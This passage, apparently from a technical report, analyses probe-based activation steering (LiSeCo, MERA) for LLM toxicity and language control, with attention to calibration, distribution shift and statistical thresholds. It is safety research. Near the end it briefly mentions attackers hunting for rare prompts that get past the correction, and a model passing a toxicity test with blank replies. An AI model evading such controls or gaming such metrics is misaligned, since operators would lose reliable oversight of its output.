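### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy is the share of texts that a probe puts on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. The AUROC measures only ranking, which is how often an unsafe text scores higher than a safe one. Sadeghi and Becker use it to compare directions. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that one in ten of the texts it gives a probability of 0.1 is unsafe.

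To check calibration, a researcher sorts held-out texts into bins by predicted probability and plots the share of unsafe texts in each bin against the bin's average prediction. This plot, called a reliability curve, follows the diagonal for a calibrated probe. An overconfident probe's curve is too flat. It runs above the diagonal at low predictions, where unsafe texts are more common than predicted, and below it at high predictions, where they are less common. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of texts.

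For example, suppose half of 1,000 texts are unsafe. A probe gives 500 texts a 0.9 probability of being unsafe and the other 500 a probability of 0.1, but 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are actually unsafe. The table compares this probe with two alternatives.

| Predictions | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 |
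| 0.5 for every text | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two probes have the same accuracy and AUROC, so neither measure can detect miscalibration. ECE can, but a useless probe that predicts 0.5 for every text gets a perfect ECE. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), ranks all three probes correctly. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies the recalibration of language models that grade other models' answers, relies mainly on the Brier score and the similar log loss for this reason. It also warns that ECE depends on the choice of bins. With the usual ten bins of equal width, predictions of 0.005 and 0.09 fall into the same bin, so even a very low ECE is weak evidence about calibration at LiSeCo's best limit of 0.005.

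Scores often rank answers well without being calibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reports this for the probabilities that chat models give to multiple-choice answers. Twenty labelled questions were still enough to choose an abstention threshold that substantially improved the results, though it was not quite optimal.

The linear probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) detected wrong answers to medical questions better than simple measures based on the model's output, by 6 to 11 points of AUROC, but their raw probabilities were severely miscalibrated. The calibration test used only about 100 texts per probe, too few to measure the miscalibration precisely. In a bin of ten texts with a true risk of 0.5, the observed share of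 wrong answers differs from 0.5 by an average of 0.12 through chance alone.

If a threshold only has to trigger a warning, it is enough for the probe to rank activations well, because the operator can find a suitable value by trial and error. But Cheng and Amo Alonso present LiSeCo's limits as interpretable scores, which also requires the probe to be calibrated.

### An overconfident probe

For the first probe in the table, the true log-odds are half the probe score. A prediction of 0.1 corresponds to a score of −2.20, so the true log-odds are −1.10 and the true risk is 0.25. If LiSeCo corrects an activation to a threshold of 0.1, and the corrected activation is as risky as a natural one with the same score, the text will still be unsafe a quarter of the time.

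The stricter the limit, the larger the factor by which the true risk exceeds it. With the same relationship between scores and true log-odds, a limit of 0.005 leaves a risk of 0.066, which is 13 times the limit. The limit of 10⁻⁸ that worked best for Michaelov and colleagues would leave a risk of 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times the limit. To bring the true risk down to 0.1, the operator would have to set the limit at 0.012.

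Overconfidence of this kind means the probe's weights are too large. This puts the boundaries for strict limits too close to the 0.5 boundary, so the corrections stop too early.

Training can easily produce such weights. LiSeCo's language probes were trained on about 1,600 sentences, while an activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries. With fewer sentences than entries, some set of weights can almost always separate the training sentences perfectly, and scaling those weights up always brings the predictions closer to the labels. Without a penalty on large weights, they keep growing as long as training continues. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their probes for 1,000 passes through the data and did not tune the settings, since the probes were already accurate. For the language task, the meaning of a limit such as 0.005 therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

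### A different base rate

The base rate is the overall share of unsafe texts. If a probe is calibrated on balanced classes, and only the base rate π changes, Bayes' theorem gives

true log-odds = probe score + ln(π / (1 − π))

The last term is zero when half the texts are unsafe. When 5% are unsafe, it is −2.94, so a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 0.05, and a prediction of 0.1 corresponds to a true risk of 0.006.

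Here the probe overestimates the risk. An operator who wants a risk of at most 0.1 could allow predictions of up to 0.68, so a limit of 0.1 makes LiSeCo correct many activations that need no correction. The probe underestimates the risk if unsafe texts become more common than in training. If 80% of texts are unsafe, perhaps because users are trying to provoke the model, a prediction of 0.1 corresponds to a risk of 0.31.

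Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their toxicity probes on a balanced set of comments, but their models rarely wrote toxic text unprompted. In a sample of 1,000 texts, only 93 began with ten harmless words that led Llama to write a toxic continuation.

Adding a constant to the score works only if nothing but the base rate has changed. Safe and unsafe texts must each produce the same kinds of activations as in training. A chatbot for doctors could violate this condition by writing harmless sentences about body parts that the training comments mentioned mostly in insults.

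### When only the prediction changes

Suppose the probe is perfectly calibrated and the base rate is the same as in training. Of 1,000 activations with a prediction of 0.8, 800 lead to unsafe text. LiSeCo moves all 1,000 predictions to 0.1. If the later layers don't respond to changes along the probe's weights, the model still writes 800 unsafe texts, even though the probe now gives every activation a probability of 0.1.

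The probe was calibrated on activations without any intervention. Among those with a score of 0.1, one in ten leads to unsafe text. A corrected activation has the same score because the correction was chosen to produce it, so the probability that it leads to unsafe text may not be 10%.

All corrected activations end with the same score, so a correction also discards information about risk. In this example, the original prediction of 0.8 is still accurate after the correction, so a program that flags risky texts should store the original scores.

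Recalibrating the probe on corrected activations would raise its prediction from 0.1 to 0.8, but neither recalibration nor a stricter limit would make the texts safer.

Liu's experiments on medical questions come close to this case. Across questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002.

### What LiSeCo's threshold controls

Cheng and Amo Alonso note that the probes should be calibrated to the scoring function, the external classifier that also judges the generated text. They report the probes' accuracy but no reliability curves or calibration errors. There are several reasons to doubt that the probes are calibrated while the model generates text.

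LiSeCo trains its probes on the last token of complete texts but applies them to the latest token at every step, including mid-sentence. Few comments end with "You are such a", so the training data contain little evidence about the activation at that point. Liu's probe had the same problem with intermediate tokens. Every probe after the first controlled layer may also receive an activation altered by earlier corrections, and the training data contain none of these.

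The toxicity labels can also cause confusion, because the classifier that produces them usually gives scores close to 0 or 1. Cross-entropy, the loss Cheng and Amo Alonso used, trains a probe to predict the average label for each kind of activation. A prediction of 0.1 therefore usually means that about nine in ten texts with that kind of activation have labels near 0 and one has a label near 1, not that the text is slightly rude. So an operator who wants to allow mild sarcasm can't do it by setting the limit to 0.1.

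Sentiment labels vary continuously, so a score of 0.5 can describe a lukewarm review. As the limits rose, the sentiment of individual generated texts became gradually more negative. In the toxicity task, most texts stayed near one extreme or the other, and only the share of toxic ones changed.

To see how the threshold affects the output, Cheng and Amo Alonso ran LiSeCo with ranges 0.02 wide, centred at values from 0.01 to 0.99. They counted a text as unwanted if the external classifier gave it a probability above 0.5. For every model and task, the share of unwanted texts rose with the centre of the range but did not equal it. The share ran from 0 to 1 in the language task, varied less for sentiment, and varied least for toxicity. Near-binary labels can't explain the weak control of toxicity, since the language labels were binary too.

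Changing the limit therefore moves the share of unwanted text in the expected direction, but the limit's value does not match that share. The curves were also measured with narrow ranges rather than the usual upper limit. A range of 0.49 to 0.51 pulls every activation to about 0.5, even one that started at 0.02, whereas an upper limit of 0.51 leaves that activation unchanged. The uncontrolled model had also written unwanted text for half the toxicity and sentiment prompts in the test set, so the shares would probably be different for ordinary prompts.

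Taken literally, the best upper limit of 0.005 allows one toxic text in 200. The experiments could not have confirmed a rate this low, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.005 takes 598 texts even if none is toxic, and the toxicity test had only 160 to 186 prompts per model. So 0.005, like the much lower limit of Michaelov and colleagues, is better understood as a setting for the correction's strength than as a measured risk.

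### Poems, parliamentary proceedings and code

Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested the probes under distribution shift. They had trained the English-to-Spanish probes on sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks. Without retraining the probes or changing the limit of 0.005, they applied them to 100 English openings from each of three other sources (poems, European Parliament proceedings (EuroParl) and code). The table gives the external classifier's average probability that the continuation is Spanish.

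| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| EuroParl | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral did as well as before on poems and EuroParl and slightly worse on code, where they often wrote the comments in Spanish. Gemma got worse on all three, falling from 0.913 to 0.287 on code.

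The per-layer guarantee holds for any text, although Cheng and Amo Alonso write that the theoretical guarantees hold in-distribution. Only the effect on the text depends on the distribution, so Gemma's activations should have met the limit of 0.005 even where the continuation was mostly not Spanish.

Gemma's failures may not be calibration failures, either. It often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. When given a line of code that defines a list of numbers, for example, it added comments in Portuguese, for which a very low predicted probability of English would be correct. This fits the suggestion by Michaelov and colleagues that a correction away from English can end up in a third language's region. In other cases, Gemma switched to Spanish late. After a EuroParl opening, it wrote in English about the British government's cyber security strategy and changed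 to Spanish partway through a list. The classifier may also be less reliable on code, because even a program with Spanish comments contains English keywords.

### Recalibration and its limits

An engineer with labelled data can recalibrate a probe without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, which would be 2 for the overconfident probe. Platt scaling usually also fits a constant shift, so it can correct for a new base rate. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. None of these methods reverses the order of two scores, so recalibrating LiSeCo's probe can only slide the hyperplane along w, without changing the direction of the correction.

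This also means recalibration can't repair a loss of ranking. Mishra and colleagues measured such losses by changing one aspect of the text at a time. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in the style of a patient, a clinical note or an informal internet post. Probes trained on the textbook style lost about 0.10 of AUROC on the other styles. Probes lost only about 0.03 on medical specialties missing from their training data, but the textbook probes lost 0.12 and 0.21 on questions from two other collections. The format of the questions did not explain the last two drops. Mishra and colleagues conclude that part of what a probe learns is specific to the dataset.

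A shift can also make a threshold almost useless. The probes in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. Their ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on the original kind of data and 0.81 on an external benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark was 13.8% with the original threshold and 86.8% with a threshold chosen on the benchmark itself.

These two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%. This would happen if the old threshold put nearly every case on one side and the new threshold put nearly every case on the other. Always giving the more common answer would then be about as accurate as using the repaired probe. The recovery in accuracy may therefore be less impressive than it looks.

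The repair also needs labels from the new data. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing a score by a positive number can't move it across zero, the score that corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Some methods estimate a new base rate without labels, but they start from the share of positive predictions, which the faulty threshold has distorted. Using labels to adjust the threshold made accuracy slightly worse when the base rate had not changed, and an operator may not know the new base rate.

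Another approach is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states that, for this to work, the risk for a given input must stay the same and the calibration data must cover every kind of input that occurs in use. LiSeCo's corrections can violate both conditions. They may produce activations where there are no natural ones to reweight. Even if a corrected activation equals a natural one, the earlier tokens in the text are different, and later layers also use those tokens, so the risk can differ.

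### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An engineer can choose a threshold with a guarantee even if the probe is badly calibrated. Suppose the engineer collects 199 unsafe texts, sorts them by probe score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new unsafe text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order, so it falls below the threshold with probability 10/200, or 5%. This is the basic argument of conformal prediction. It assumes only exchangeability, which means that every order of the texts is equally likely.

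The 5% is the share of unsafe texts that the probe misses. An operator may care more about the share of unsafe texts among those that pass, which also depends on how common unsafe texts are. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) keeps a similar rate, the share of errors among accepted answers, within a limit by setting a threshold on the model's uncertainty. Within that limit, the model still answers as many questions as possible.

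Thresholds transfer well when the data are exchangeable. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), thresholds set on a random half of the test questions produced abstention rates on the other half that differed from the intended rates by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. The random split made the two halves exchangeable, so this is the easiest case. The test also concerned how often the model abstained, which is easier to control than how often it was wrong.

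*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a shift between calibration and test data removes the guarantee, and measures calibration under such shifts. When the language changed, its main method had an expected calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. Another version was well calibrated on the original data but did worse than the token probabilities when the type of maths problem changed, so good calibration on the original data was a poor guide to calibration after a shift.

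All these methods accept or reject an answer without changing the activations that lead to it. LiSeCo changes the activations, so they are not exchangeable with the natural ones used for calibration. A threshold chosen with the correction off therefore has no guarantee when the correction is on. An engineer has to measure the results with the correction running.

### MERA

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou et al., 2025) takes this approach with Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), a method intended to make a model answer more questions correctly. At each layer, a linear probe predicts the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

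MERA uses LiSeCo's formula without the intercept or the logistic function. Whenever the predicted error w·h for an activation h exceeds a threshold α, MERA adds the multiple of w that lowers the prediction to α. It does this at all layers and token positions.

In one formula, Hedström and colleagues write this multiple as max(0, (α − w·h) / ‖w‖²), but the max should be a min. As printed, the formula leaves activations with a high predicted error unchanged and moves those with a low predicted error up to the threshold. Their version for logistic probes repeats this mistake and also subtracts the predicted probability instead of the score. These are probably misprints, since the method worked in the experiments.

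The main difference from LiSeCo is in how MERA chooses the threshold. Hedström and colleagues set aside a calibration set of questions with known answers, separate from the probes' training data. They try ten values of α, each time running the model with the correction on and measuring the change in accuracy. A value qualifies only if the gain exceeds

ε + √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

where ε is the smallest gain worth having, K is the number of values tried, N is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong decision. The formula includes K because the more values one tries, the more likely it is that one of them looks good by luck. With ten values, ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, the gain must be more than 8.7 percentage points on 500 questions, or 4.4 points on 2,000. MERA uses the qualifying value with the largest gain. If no value qualifies, it abstains, which here means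 leaving the model's activations alone for that whole task.

This guarantee no longer depends on the probe's calibration. If the probe is overconfident, the search can choose a stricter threshold. If the correction changes only the probe's prediction, no threshold improves accuracy, and MERA will very probably abstain.

The intended guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, MERA does not choose a threshold whose true gain is ε or less. The printed version refers instead to the gain on the calibration set, which is above ε by construction. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. The stated margin is for quantities that range from 0 to 1. But correcting the activations can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, so the change on each question ranges from −1 to 1, and the inequality requires a margin twice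 as large. The smaller margin may still be enough in practice if the correction changes few answers.

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with one to three billion parameters, using five tasks. They scored each change in accuracy as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. A rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, since it is half the possible improvement, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5. They read the models' answers in two ways, which gave 60 results. MERA improved accuracy in 24, left it the same in 34 and lowered it slightly (−0.01) in two.

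Most of the gains were on simple tasks, such as recognising spam. On the two sets of harder exam questions, accuracy rose in only 3 of 24 cases. Fixed steering along a logistic probe's weights was much less predictable. For one model on the spam task, it scored 0.88 with one way of reading the answer and −1.00, the worst possible score, with the other.

Hedström and colleagues also combined their procedure for choosing the threshold with a difference in means, which in one case raised a score from −0.05 to 0.52. The procedure therefore does not depend on the error probe, and an engineer could use it to choose LiSeCo's limit.

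### What such a guarantee leaves out

An operator could collect 1,000 prompts, run LiSeCo on them with ten different limits and have someone judge whether the generated texts are toxic. Suppose the best limit leads to 5 toxic texts. With 95% confidence, the true rate of toxic texts at that limit is below about 1.4%, by an exact binomial calculation that allows for the ten attempts. This figure applies to the generated text, unlike the limit on the probe's prediction.

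The guarantee applies to an average over new prompts from the same source, with the same model, sampling settings and correction. An average can hide large differences between kinds of prompts. If 2% of the prompts are in German and half of those lead to toxic text, the overall rate can still be 1%. The operator would need enough German prompts to test them separately.

Exchangeability also fails if people choose their prompts in response to the system. An attacker can search for the rare prompts that still work and use them repeatedly, so a low average failure rate is no protection. Ordinary users may change their prompts too, for example by rephrasing a request after a bland answer. A test on prompts collected before the operator introduced the correction would miss this.

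If a classifier labels the texts, the guarantee applies to the classifier's labels, including the wrong ones. Having people check a random sample of the texts would show how often the classifier misses toxic text.

The guarantee covers only the quantity the operator measures. For example, a model that replied to everything with a blank line would pass a toxicity test. MERA partly avoids this problem because accuracy is its goal, but Hedström and colleagues warn that their corrections could still harm the model's general abilities, which they did not test. An operator who wants to reduce toxicity would also have to measure the usefulness of the same texts and require each limit to pass both tests.
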